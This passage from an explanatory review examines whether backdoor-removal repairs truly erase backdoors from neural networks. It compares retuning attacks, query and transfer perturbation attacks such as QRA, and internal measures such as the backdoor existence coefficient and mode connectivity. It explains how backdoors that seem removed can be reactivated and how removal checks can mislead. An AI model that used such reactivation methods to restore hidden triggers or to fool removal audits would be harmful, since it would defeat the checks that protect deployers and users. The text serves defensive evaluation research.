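- Ordinary training of the generator requires gradients through the repaired model, which its outputs alone do not provide.

QRA as published therefore needs roughly the same access as the weight-access version of Zhu, Liang and Wu's attack, plus the backdoored model from before the repair. But unlike the retuning test, it does not require the attacker to alter the model that other people use. This could matter if the repaired model is public and a company runs an unmodified copy of it.

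The transfer result is more relevant to an attacker who cannot get the repaired weights. Min and colleagues built the generator for a model repaired by one method and tried it on models repaired by other methods. The average ASR was 32.1%, less than half of the average gain in the direct test. It was also well below the 70% to 99% that Zhu, Liang and Wu achieved by transfer, though they fitted each perturbation to three repaired models at once and used different attacks and limits.

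Zhu, Liang and Wu's query attack is the only method described here that builds its perturbation entirely from the target model's outputs. Its averages of 43% to 75% are therefore the best evidence of what an attacker can do with only the trigger and query access to a deployed model.

### QRA against ten attacks in 2026

The 2026 re-test by Zhu and colleagues included QRA as well as retuning, with the same limit of 16/255. Its set-up follows that of Min and colleagues, but the query-only attacker Zhu and colleagues have in mind could not build the generator that way. The results are therefore more useful as a second diagnosis of the repaired models than as a measure of the risk from such an attacker.

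| Repair | All ten attacks, original trigger | All ten attacks, QRA | Attacks with ASR below 10% after repair | Those attacks, original trigger | Those attacks, QRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 56.2% | 5 | 4.1% | 49.4% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 45.0% | 6 | 1.9% | 28.6% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 44.8% | 6 | 2.5% | 23.2% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 45.7% | 7 | 4.4% | 39.6% |

QRA restored some backdoors that had seemed to be gone. After BTI-DBF, Narcissus rose from 1.4% to 92.2% and WaNet from 8.0% to 79.3%. After ANP, Refool rose from 0.7% to 71.0%. But the averages across only the repairs that had worked are all below 50%, and below 30% for the two pruning methods. These averages are lower than the original 2024 tests suggested.

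On average, retuning brought back more of the backdoor than QRA did after each of the four repairs. The gap was widest for SAU, where retuning restored the seven suppressed backdoors to 77.4%, almost twice the level QRA reached. Evidently, a small change to the input cannot always reproduce the effect of a small change to the weights.

QRA also failed to reactivate the backdoors that retuning had failed to reactivate. BadNets stayed at 2.4% after ANP and at 0.9% after RNP, and ISSBA stayed at 2.3% after BTI-DBF. The generator learns from the retuned copy, which had not relearned the backdoor either, so these results don't independently confirm that the backdoors were gone.

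Exact repair again did best, with an average of 1.5% under QRA. But the comparison probably favours it, because the generator's second term penalises perturbations that fool an exactly repaired model. When the target is itself an exactly repaired model, the two terms conflict. The Refool results suggest that this conflict matters, since after exact repair, retuning restored the attack to 70.8% but QRA restored it only to 4.3%.

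### When the original trigger still causes mistakes

All of these tests count how often the attacker's label comes back. The original trigger may also still cause other mistakes, which robust accuracy is designed to reveal. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) measure this effect with a recovery difference ratio (RDR), which is close to zero when the repaired model gives triggered images their correct labels again and higher when it does not. They also test their new repair against Zhu, Liang and Wu's attack.

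Their repair uses a mask and its approximate inverse to learn which network channels to prune. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep the network's normal abilities, while the inverse should do the opposite. A second set of learned values protects channels that both tasks depend on, so that neither version removes too much. Because the defender does not have the real trigger, the method searches for input changes that alter the full network's answer and have the same effect on the network with the inverse mask. Such changes are likely to depend on the backdoor. The method then adjusts the mask until the pruned network classifies the changed images correctly.

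Dunnett and colleagues compared repairs across 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, with datasets that included CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. These are the medians when the defender had 100 clean images per class, multiplied by 100:

| Repair | ASR | RDR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 16.7 | 56.9 |
| SAU | 2.3 | 37.1 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.9 | 24.4 |
| Invertible masks | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 3.3 | 15.5 |

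BTI-DBF and SAU had the lowest ASRs, but FT-SAM and the invertible masks restored the correct labels better. With only two clean images per class, SAU, BTI-DBF and FT-SAM all had ASRs below 5, but their RDRs were between 55 and 58. The invertible masks had a better RDR, 38.9, but still left many triggered images misclassified.

A high RDR does not prove that the old backdoor is still there. The trigger may cause mistakes just by covering part of the image, and a damaged model may make more mistakes of every kind.

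## Is it the old backdoor, or would a clean model fail too?

When a repaired model gives the attacker's label again, part of the old backdoor may have survived, or the same attack might also have worked on a model that never had one. Someone who can read an image classifier's weights can often find a single faint pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, that pushes most images into a class of their choice. Any network can also learn a new backdoor from enough poisoned examples. If the second explanation is right, the experiments found or created a new weakness that the researchers mistook for the old one.

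The objection is most serious for input reactivation. The attacker submits the old trigger together with a perturbation, and a high ASR does not show which of the two caused the misclassifications. A clean model has not learned to respond to the checkerboard, so nearly all of its ASR must come from the perturbation. The evidence that the backdoor survived is therefore the difference between the repaired model's ASR and a clean model's ASR under the same attack.

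### How much remains after subtraction?

Zhu, Liang and Wu ran their attack on clean models as well, with the usual limit of 0.05 on the perturbation. These are the average ASRs:

| Setting | Clean, weight access | Repaired, weight access | Difference | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 | 56.98% | 59.93% | 2.95 |
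| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 | 14.02% | 40.81% | 26.79 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 | 50.87% | 61.81% | 10.94 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 | 43.60% | 51.04% | 7.44 |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 17.59 | 41.37% | 53.40% | 12.03 |

In the paper's main result, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, access to the weights raised the average attack success rate of repaired models by 76.9 percentage points, from 17.0% to 93.9%. Most of that increase is weak evidence that the old backdoor survived, since the attack also reached 85.0% on clean models, only 8.9 points lower. If the clean models started near 1%, as they did in the tests by Min and colleagues, their rate rose by about 84 points, more than that of the repaired models.

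On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeds on 85% of triggered images in clean models, which leaves little room for Zhu, Liang and Wu to show a difference. It failed on 15.0% of triggered images in the clean models and 6.1% in the repaired ones, a sizeable relative gap. Tiny ImageNet is a better test because the attack succeeds much less often on clean models, and there the difference is 31 points. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes instead of ten, which probably makes it harder to push every image into the same one. A tighter limit on the perturbation might show a clearer difference on CIFAR-10 too.

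The repaired averages are also somewhat too high for a comparison with the clean model, because they include repairs that had already failed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, repair brought the ASR below 10% in 32 of the 42 combinations of repair method and backdoor attack. Across those 32, the reactivation attack averaged 92.1% with weight access and 55.5% with queries. The query figure is slightly lower than the clean model's 57.0%, but the comparison is rough because the clean figure averages over all seven backdoor attacks, which the 32 combinations do not cover evenly.

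Comparing one repair at a time avoids most of this problem. The table below shows how many percentage points each repair's average ASR was above or below the clean model's. It excludes Neural Cleanse and NAD, which had left several backdoors working.

| Repair | Weight access | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| FT-SAM | +11.0 | +18.1 |
| SAU | +6.5 | −13.8 |
| FST | +11.5 | −1.7 |

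Of the four repair methods, only FT-SAM left models clearly easier to attack than a clean model in both cases. The query attack did much worse on models repaired with SAU than on a clean model, but this does not prove that SAU removed the backdoors. SAU and I-BAU resemble adversarial training, which makes networks harder to fool in general, so a model repaired with either might resist attack better than a clean model and still contain some of the backdoor. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to attack a clean model that had been through the same repair.

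The CIFAR-10 query results still show a real weakness, because the repaired models gave more than half of the perturbed images the attacker's label. But an attacker could have done about as well against a model never trained on poisoned images. The old trigger gave the attacker little or no advantage, except perhaps against models repaired with FT-SAM.

The table of clean models covers attacks that use weight access or queries, but not transfer attacks, which produced some of the highest ASRs. A clean control would be especially useful for transfer attacks. If a perturbation fitted to three repaired models worked on a fourth but failed on a clean model, the repaired models would probably share something that the clean model lacks.

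### Does the reactivated trigger work like the old one?

In their conference slides, Zhu, Liang and Wu compare the reactivated trigger with a general adversarial perturbation, which they search for without using the original trigger. They report three differences but give no figures.

The first piece of evidence is that the original trigger and the reactivated one produce very similar activations inside the network, and both differ markedly from the general perturbation. This is the most direct reply to the objection, because it concerns how the attack works and not just how often. However, the reactivated trigger is the original plus a small change, so some similarity in activations would follow from that alone. It would be useful to feed the same reactivated images to a clean model and check how similar the activations are there.

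They also found that a search starting from the original trigger reaches a high ASR more easily and quickly than a search for a general perturbation. Both searches attack the same kind of repaired model, so the model's general fragility cannot explain the difference, and the trigger itself must be helping the search. The old backdoor may not be the reason it helps, because some triggers might help in a clean model too. The Blended pattern, for example, covers the whole image and may hide some of the evidence for the correct class.

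The third difference, better tolerance of random noise, would be expected if the old backdoor were responsible. The network learned the trigger from thousands of different images, so its response to the trigger should not depend on exact pixel values, whereas a network's response to a pattern that a search has fitted to it often does.

Together, these findings make it likely that the old trigger contributes to the attack in at least some repaired models. They do not show how much of the 93.9% it accounts for, but the clean-model figures suggest that on CIFAR-10 it often accounts for little.

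### Was the low result on clean models built into QRA?

Min and colleagues had the same problem with QRA, whose perturbations at first fooled clean models too. They suspected that the generator was exploiting ordinary adversarial weaknesses instead of accurately recovering the reactivated trigger, so they added the penalty for fooling an exactly repaired model.

With the penalty in place, clean models rarely predicted the attacker's label. Min and colleagues conclude that QRA's perturbations accurately reflect the weight changes needed to reactivate the backdoor and are not typical adversarial perturbations.

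This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The exactly repaired model stands in for a clean one during the generator's training, which penalises success on models of that kind. Min and colleagues also chose the weight of this penalty (0.1 for LC and 0.2 for the other attacks) to keep the ASR high on repaired models while reducing it on clean ones. Because they tuned the attack to have a low ASR on clean models, that result is not an independent test.

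The penalty only partly guarantees this result, however. The clean model and the exactly repaired model are separate networks, so the penalty's effect might not have carried over from one to the other. The generator also had to find perturbations that fool a repaired model but not its exactly repaired counterpart. It succeeded, which shows that those two models respond differently to some inputs close to the trigger.

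Two clean networks trained separately would also respond differently to some inputs, so a search with the same kind of penalty might well find perturbations that fool one but not the other. A fairer control would train a generator to make a clean model imitate a backdoored one, penalise any success on a second clean model, and measure the ASR. In the published test, the clean model only received perturbations that the generator had learned for other models. Zhu, Liang and Wu's control is better in this respect because they aimed the attack at the clean model itself.

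### The control is stronger for retuning

Subtracting the clean model's result hardly changes the retuning evidence. In the running case, the clean model averaged 2.7% after retuning, while the average after every practical repair was above 80%. The clean model never exceeded 8.1% for any attack, dataset or architecture that Min and colleagues tested. A model repaired by one of the five methods ended up below the clean model only once, when the Blended backdoor at 1% poisoning returned to 0.8% after ANP and the clean model reached 2.8%. In that case, the test gives no evidence that anything useful for relearning remained.

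The gap depends on the number of poisoned images, so a gap measured with five checkerboard images might be much smaller with ten. This is acceptable as long as both models train on the same images.

A more serious possibility is that repair makes a network quick to learn any trigger. Unlike the ordinary clean model, a repaired model has been through pruning or extra fine-tuning. Exact repair provides partial evidence against this possibility, because it fine-tunes the same backdoored network but the resulting model relearns about as slowly as a clean one. However, exact repair also trains the network directly against the trigger, which the practical repairs cannot do.

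Retuning the repaired model with an unfamiliar trigger would be more informative. If the model learned a new pattern in the opposite corner as quickly as the checkerboard, the old backdoor would not explain the speed. If it learned the checkerboard much faster, the difference would be hard to explain unless some trace of the original training had survived.

### Two standards of erasure

If a repaired model relearns its backdoor exactly as fast as a clean model would learn it, whether the repair succeeded depends on the standard. One standard is that the repaired model should match a clean model. A more demanding one is that it should resist learning the backdoor better than a clean model does.

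In 2026 Zhu and colleagues proposed a formal version of the first standard, which they call complete backdoor unlearning. It has two conditions:

repaired(x) = clean(x) for every ordinary input x

repaired(x) = clean(x) for every poisoned input x

Like robust accuracy, this definition is stricter than a low ASR. A model that labels an image of a frog with a checkerboard as "truck" fails the second condition if the clean model labels it "frog". But the definition covers only the model's outputs on two sets of inputs, with its weights fixed, so a model could meet both conditions and still relearn the backdoor within an epoch.

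Zhu and colleagues' theoretical argument goes further than the definition. They use an approximation in which a network's output changes in proportion to its weights. Under this approximation, the repaired and clean models give the same output for x when

g(x) · (θ_repaired − θ_clean) = 0

where θ stands for a model's weights and g(x) is the gradient, which describes how the output for x responds to each weight. From this they infer that the repair should exactly reverse the weight change that the backdoor caused. The repaired model would then have the clean model's weights, and would of course relearn at the same speed. But the equation also holds whenever the difference in weights is at right angles to the gradients for the images in question. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so many different models could satisfy it on a limited set of images. For the question of survival, the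 matching standard should therefore also cover behaviour under attack, with the same retuning and the same search for perturbations applied to both models.

The second standard is closer to what someone deploying a model might want, and exact repair sometimes meets it. In six of the seven settings that Min and colleagues tested, the exactly repaired models had a lower average ASR after retuning than the clean models, though by about one percentage point at most.

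Such resistance does not necessarily mean the backdoor was erased. Exact repair trains the network on frogs with checkerboards, labeled "frog", so the network may learn to ignore the checkerboard while some of its neurons still detect it. A repair could also do well on this standard by making the network slow to learn anything new. A model that relearns the backdoor as fast as a clean model learns it has no special protection, but that speed is not evidence that the old backdoor survived. Matching a clean model is therefore the more sensible standard for the narrower question of whether the backdoor survived.

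### When exact repair fails

The 2026 re-test by Zhu and colleagues shows why exact repair cannot simply replace a clean model as the reference. These are the ASRs of exactly repaired models after retuning:

| Dataset | Average | Highest | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.04% | Refool, 70.80% | ISSBA, 26.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.24% | Blended, 42.30% | Refool, 0.10% |
| GTSRB | 0.40% | BadNets, 3.30% | SIG, 0.72% |

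Exact repair had reduced Refool to 2.6% and ISSBA to zero on CIFAR-10, and two poisoned images were then enough to bring Refool back to 70.8%. Either exact repair left part of the backdoor in place, or Refool is so easy to learn that a clean model would have picked it up from the same two images. The table of results has no row for a clean model, so it cannot settle the matter. (Zhu and colleagues do state that clean models resist retuning strongly.)

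The backdoors returned only weakly after some of the other repairs. Refool returned to 27.0% after RNP and to 11.6% after one version of BI-BAU, and ISSBA returned to 2.3% after BTI-DBF. So not every network learns these backdoors quickly from so few images, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. This evidence isn't decisive, because those repairs may have made the networks slower to learn than a clean model would be.

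The attack alone does not explain the failures either. Refool was the worst case on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 0.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Blended was at zero on CIFAR-10 but reached 42.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Each test used one or two poisoned images, so chance could play a large part.

Exact repair can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered average clean accuracy from 47.8% to 38.7%. The repaired models mostly resisted retuning, but they can hardly count as equivalent to clean models after losing nine points. They come much closer to meeting the second standard than the first.

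### What a sound test needs

The most important control is a clean model with the same architecture, trained on the same data without the poison. Ideally, one copy is left alone and another goes through the repair under test. The untouched copy shows how well the attack works on an ordinary network, and comparing the two shows whether the repair itself makes a network easier or harder to attack.

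Researchers then need to test all the models under the same conditions. For retuning, this means using the same poisoned and ordinary images, learning rate and number of weight updates. For input attacks, they need the same perturbation limit, number of queries and set of triggered images, and they need to run a new search on each model. If they fit a perturbation to a repaired model and then only try it on a clean one, the clean model gets an easier test.

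A single measurement can also be misleading. In the 2022 BadNets experiment by Sha and colleagues, the repaired and clean models differed greatly after two epochs but hardly at all after seven. Researchers should therefore report the whole relearning curve, preferably for several numbers of poisoned images. For input attacks, they should plot ASR against the perturbation limit, because almost any model will fail if the limit is loose enough.

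Finally, the test needs repeated runs with different random seeds. Min and colleagues averaged only three, and the outcome of retuning on a single Blended image may depend heavily on which image is used. Some of the repeats should also start from a newly trained backdoored model. Repeats that all start from the same model would show how much the retuning varies, but not whether the repair would work on another model trained with the same backdoor.

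## How can a leftover backdoor be measured inside the network?

Retuning and altered triggers expose a leftover backdoor by reactivating it, but researchers can also look for one directly by comparing activations, the values a network's neurons produce for a given input. If a repaired model's neurons respond to the checkerboard much as the backdoored model's did, part of the backdoor has probably survived, even if the final label is now correct. Zhu, Liang and Wu based a score on this comparison, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored model.

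### Calculating the BEC

The calculation takes a set of triggered images and three models with the same architecture: the backdoored model, its repaired version and a clean model.

Zhu, Liang and Wu first find the neurons most involved in the backdoor. They use an existing measure, trigger-activated change (TAC), which is the average change in a neuron's activation when the trigger is added to an image. A neuron that hardly responds to an image of a plain frog but responds strongly when a checkerboard is added has a high TAC. They select the high-TAC neurons in each layer of the backdoored model, then record the activations at the same positions in all three models.

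The second step compares the models layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of the selected activations in two models, with one row for each triggered image and one column for each activation. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the common linear form of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each table has only one column, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. With many columns, it is high when the two models agree about which images resemble each other.

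The third step rescales the similarities. Even a clean model will resemble the backdoored one to some extent, because both learned to classify the same photographs. Each layer's score therefore measures how far the repaired model lies above that baseline:

layer score = (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

Here S_repaired is the CKA between the repaired and backdoored models, S_clean is the CKA between the clean and backdoored models, and the 1 is the backdoored model's CKA with itself. If S_repaired is 0.8 and S_clean is 0.3 in one layer, that layer's score is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71, so the repaired model is still closer to the backdoored end of the scale. The BEC is the average of these scores over all layers.

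### High scores at a low ASR

In 2024, Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) often stayed high after repairs had brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. They also plotted the activations in the last four convolutional layers, and the same neurons stood out in the repaired model as in the backdoored one. They concluded that the backdoors were dormant.

SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low BECs, which Zhu, Liang and Wu attribute to these methods' similarity to adversarial training. FST had a notably high BEC, although its ASR was among the lowest. FST's new last layer should force the internal features to change, but the high BEC suggests that they changed too little and that FST mostly cut the link between the backdoor's features and the attacker's label. The model would then only have to rebuild that link, which would explain why a few poisoned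 images restored the backdoor so easily in the retuning test.

For each attack, Zhu, Liang and Wu also correlated the repaired models' BECs with the ASRs that input reactivation achieved when it had access to the weights. The correlation was strong for most attacks, and they propose using the BEC to indicate how secure a repaired model is.

This evidence is limited because there were only six repairs, so each correlation rests on about six points. The ASRs also sometimes hardly differed; for Blended, they all lay between 98.4% and 99.9%. Neural Cleanse had left four of the seven backdoors untouched, and an untouched model will naturally have both a high BEC and a high ASR. FT-SAM does not fit the pattern well, because its BEC was low but its average ASR under this attack was almost the same as FST's.

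### Limits of the score

A defender cannot normally calculate the BEC, because it requires triggered images, which the defender does not have, and a clean model, which would make the repair unnecessary. Zhu, Liang and Wu accept that a repair method cannot optimise the BEC directly, but they expect that their attack would have difficulty overcoming a repair that lowered both the BEC and the ASR.

CKA also doesn't measure the overall strength of the activations. If a repair shrank all the selected activations to a tenth of their size, CKA would still be 1, even though the signal might now be too weak to affect the label. And because every image in the set carries the trigger, subtracting the column averages removes whatever the trigger adds equally to all of them. For a checkerboard in a fixed position, that could be a large part of its effect. CKA then compares only how the activations vary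 from one triggered image to the next. This variation may still reflect the backdoor, for example if the trigger suppresses the differences between frogs and ships, but only indirectly.

A high similarity also does not prove that the neurons influence the label, since they may only respond to the checkerboard. To show this influence, researchers would have to change the neurons' activations and see whether the label changes.

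The score depends on which layers and how many neurons go into it. The original definition gives a range of 0 to 1, but the formula can produce negative values. In a layer where the clean and backdoored models are very similar, small differences produce large scores. If S_clean is 0.95 and S_repaired is 0.90, the layer scores −1, enough to cancel out the score of another layer where the backdoor is fully intact.

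### The 2026 version

Zhu and colleagues used the BEC in 2026 to check whether their defence, BI-BAU, removes backdoors from the internal layers. They made two changes. They used only the last ten of ResNet-18's 20 convolutional layers, on the grounds that early layers capture general features and are more prone to noise. They also dealt with negative values by passing the average through an S-shaped function:

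adjusted BEC = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(BEC − 0.5)))

The adjusted score always lies between 0 and 1, but a clean model no longer scores 0. Putting the original reference values into the formula gives 0.12 for a clean model and 0.88 for the backdoored one.

Zhu and colleagues call this a layer-wise analysis, but they publish only one score for each combination of repair and attack. The table below gives each repair's average score over all seven attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Refool, IAD, ISSBA and Narcissus). EP is another pruning method, and the BI-BAU row is for the version that does not require knowing the attacker's label.

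| Repair | Adjusted BEC | Lowest and highest | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP | 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.85 | 45.5% | n/a |
| ANP | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.68 | 15.8% | 44.1% |
| I-BAU | 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.68 | 25.2% | n/a |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.44 | 0.19 to 0.67 | 17.8% | n/a |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 7.3% | 71.2% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 6.4% | 80.4% |
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 1.5% | 9.6% |

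(The two ASR columns come from separate sets of results, and some of the repaired models probably differ.)

BI-BAU had the lowest score for five of the seven attacks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it removes the backdoor's internal features and leaves models significantly closer to a clean model than other repairs do. But its average score is barely below SAU's, and the backdoors in models repaired with SAU came back strongly after retuning.

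The scores also do not show how close a repaired model is to a clean one. Of the 49 scores, 11 are below 0.12, the score of a clean model, so those repaired models resembled the backdoored model less than a clean model does. BI-BAU's score of 0.01 for IAD corresponds to an original BEC of about −0.56. The repair moved the model away from the backdoored one, but not necessarily towards a clean one. Zhu and colleagues define complete unlearning as matching the clean model, which makes the ideal score 0.12, not zero. Comparing the repaired and clean models directly would be a better test, but the BEC does not do this.

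Some individual scores are hard to reconcile with the ASR. After EP, the IAD backdoor still worked on 42.5% of triggered images, but its score was only 0.16, close to that of a clean model. BadNets after ANP scored 0.62 with an ASR of 0.2%, while Narcissus after I-BAU scored slightly less, 0.60, with an ASR of 99.7%.

### When the BEC and relearning disagree

The BEC and the retuning test should broadly agree if both measure what remains of the backdoor. But for six of the seven attacks, all except Narcissus, they ranked SAU and ANP in opposite order. The gap after retuning was widest for BadNets and WaNet:

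| Attack and repair | Adjusted BEC | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, SAU | 0.17 | 96.9% |
| BadNets, ANP | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| WaNet, SAU | 0.18 | 96.1% |
| WaNet, ANP | 0.58 | 6.9% |

One possible reason is that the two repairs change the network differently. ANP deletes some neurons and leaves most other weights alone, so the remaining neurons may respond much as they did before, even if the backdoor cannot work without the deleted ones. SAU retrains the network, which can change its activations in general without removing whatever makes the backdoor easy to relearn. What remains might be in the ten early layers that the 2026 score excludes, or in the constant response that CKA subtracts.

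These explanations are guesses, but researchers could test them by calculating the score for all 20 layers, and again for neurons that hardly respond to the trigger. If SAU changed those neurons just as much, its low BEC would reflect general retraining more than removal of the backdoor.

The three main measures therefore answer different questions:

| Measure | What it requires | What it detects | What it can miss or misread |
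|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | The trigger | A backdoor that still works as it is | A backdoor cut off from the output |
| Relearning speed | The trigger, the weights and a clean model for comparison | Anything left in the network that makes the backdoor easier to relearn | Leftovers that do not help relearning; a repair that makes the network quicker or slower to learn any trigger |
| BEC | The trigger, the backdoored model and a clean model | Trigger-related activations that still vary in the old way | Leftovers in excluded layers; similar activations that no longer affect the label |

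Relearning speed is more direct evidence of whether a backdoor can easily return. The BEC is more useful for suggesting where the leftovers are, as with FST. BI-BAU did well on both measures, which is better evidence than either result alone. However, the BEC results do not include SIG, the attack that returned most strongly after BI-BAU, at 33.8%.

### Following the trigger's direction

A newer measure keeps the part of the trigger's effect that CKA subtracts. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, calculate the average features of a set of images with the trigger and without it. The difference between the two averages is the backdoor direction:

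d = (mean_triggered − mean_clean) / ‖mean_triggered − mean_clean‖

They then tested whether this direction controls the label. They took 100 CIFAR-10 images without the trigger and shifted their features along d inside a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. Changing the activations changed the label, so this is causal evidence, which the BEC does not provide.

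That experiment used an unrepaired model. For repaired models, Abad and colleagues searched for image perturbations that both raise the probability of the attacker's label and move the features along d. On CIFAR-10, BAN had reduced the original trigger's ASR to 8% to 21%, but the new perturbations succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After NAD, the original trigger worked on 7% to 10% of images and the perturbations on 63% to 85%. They conclude that the repairs removed the response to one trigger but left the backdoor's region of feature space intact.

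The success rates alone do not establish this. The search could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, more than twice the limit in Zhu, Liang and Wu's main tests, and it fitted a separate perturbation to every image. In backdoored models, an ordinary search that did not use d reached success rates of 97% to 99% for three of the four attacks with a limit of 8/255. The clean-model baseline covers the original trigger but not the new perturbations, so it doesn't show how many of the successes depend on the old backdoor. A more informative test would shift the features along d in the repaired model and in a clean one, and compare how quickly the label changes.

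Abad and colleagues also show why a simpler check is unreliable. A defender without the trigger might look for perturbations that cause any misclassification, and see whether most of them lead to the same class. In a model with a working WaNet backdoor, only about 1% of such perturbations led to the attacker's class, because the search finds the nearest wrong class and the backdoor region is further away for most images.

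### Measures without the real trigger

*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a way to score components of a language model without knowing the attacker's trigger. The method simulates many attacks by training pairs of models from the same starting point, one on poisoned data and one on clean data. It extracts a "backdoor vector" from each pair and combines the vectors into a few prototypes. For a suspect model, it selects the most similar prototype and measures how strongly each component aligns with it. A defender could use this score, but not the BEC. The score's usefulness depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble the real one, and a component that aligns with the prototype may not be what makes the backdoor work.

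*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) adds a filtering layer to an image classifier and still relies on known triggers to compare the features before and after it. Triggered images strongly activate the backdoor-related neurons before the filter but not after it, while the features of ordinary images change little. This comparison measures activation strength, which CKA ignores, but it does not show whether the layers before the filter still carry the backdoor.

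Researchers also continue to infer a leftover backdoor from how quickly a model relearns it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports relearning curves for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After two pruning repairs, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair, OrthoPurify, which removes suspect directions from the weights. The researchers infer that pruning left the backdoor's structure in the weights, and that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild it from scratch. The slower curve supports the first claim better than the second, because the comparison includes an unrepaired model but no clean model to show how quickly the backdoor is learned from scratch.

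## Why might a repaired model stay close to the poisoned one?

Repairs as different as pruning and adversarial unlearning often leave a model that quickly relearns its backdoor. Min and colleagues propose a common cause. Every repair starts from the backdoored model, and most converge soon after triggered images stop getting the attacker's label. They argue that the weights are then still close to the backdoored model's, so a little fine-tuning can restore the backdoor.

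### Weights as a landscape

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so each setting of them is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The loss, which training reduces, is like the height of the ground at that point. Training moves the weights downhill until they reach a low region, or basin.

To find out whether two models share a basin, researchers mix their weights in different proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low all the way from one model to the other, the two have linear mode connectivity. If it rises in between, there is a barrier. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, define the absence of a barrier between models with weights A and B as follows, for every t from 0 to 1:

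loss((1 − t)A + tB) ≤ (1 − t) · loss(A) + t · loss(B)

In words, no mixture does worse than the corresponding average of the two losses.

Networks trained from different random starting weights usually have a barrier of high loss on the straight line between their weights, although a curved path with low loss often connects them. Fine-tuned copies of a single model usually have no such barrier. A repaired model is a modified copy of the backdoored one, so the two should share a low-loss basin on ordinary images.

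### The path between the two models

The backdoor-connected path is the straight line

W(t) = (1 − t)W0 + tW1

where W0 stands for the backdoored weights and W1 for the repaired ones. At t = 0.3, for example, the mixture is 70% backdoored and 30% repaired. Min and colleagues took mixtures along this line and, without any further training, measured their backdoor error on triggered test images. This error is 1 minus the ASR, so it is near zero for the backdoored model and near 100% for a repaired one.

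After the practical repairs, the ASR tended to climb past 20% once t fell below 0.5. After exact repair, it stayed at 2% or less at that point. The backdoor error remained high until t fell below 0.2, meaning that more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model.

Min and colleagues conclude that backdoored and repaired models lie in separate basins. They also found that the ASR stayed low along the line from each practically repaired model to the exactly repaired one, so they place all the repaired models in the same basin.

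On ordinary images, by contrast, they found almost no barrier between the backdoored and repaired models. The mixtures are therefore working classifiers, so the low ASR in the middle of the path is not simply a result of mixing breaking the network. The near absence of a barrier also means that the ordinary images in a retuning set do little to stop the weights from moving back towards the backdoor.

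The two models could still be close despite the barrier between them, since the backdoor error has no peak in the middle of the path. The error starts on a plateau at the repaired model and falls towards the backdoored one. This counts as a barrier under the definition above if the error lies above the straight line between its two end values. Cheng and Amiri also measure a barrier's height as the largest rise above the worse end, and by that measure the height here would be about zero.

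Retuning therefore does not have to cross a region of higher error. Its poisoned images carry the attacker's label, so training on them reduces the backdoor error, and the weights only have to reach the point where that error starts to drop. After an ordinary repair, the drop has begun by about halfway back to the poisoned model, while after exact repair it begins about four-fifths of the way back.

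### Is it really distance that matters?

The plots show t, which is a share of each path's length rather than a distance. Suppose exact repair moved the weights by 10 units and another repair moved them by 20. The edge would be 8 units from the exactly repaired model and 10 from the other, so the exactly repaired model would be closer to the edge even though its plot looks safer. Comparing distances would also require the length of each path.

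The sharp drop may also come partly from the ASR itself, which depends only on which label scores highest. If the class scores for a triggered frog image changed linearly along the path, and "aeroplane" led by 10 points in the backdoored model, a 10-point lead for "frog" in the repaired model would put the label flip at t = 0.5. A 40-point lead for "frog" after exact repair would put it at t = 0.2. The plots would then mostly show how large a lead the correct label has in each repaired model. Real scores do not change linearly, but plotting them alongside the ASR would show how much of the sharp drop comes from the metric.

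The comparison also covers only six methods. Models repaired by the five practical methods have short plateaus and relearn the backdoor quickly, while models given exact repair have a long plateau and relearn it slowly. But exact repair is the only method that trains on the real trigger with correct labels, which could cause both the long plateau and the slow relearning. Min and colleagues stress the importance of accurate supervision, because BTI-DBF trains on reconstructed triggers in a similar way and still fails the retuning test.

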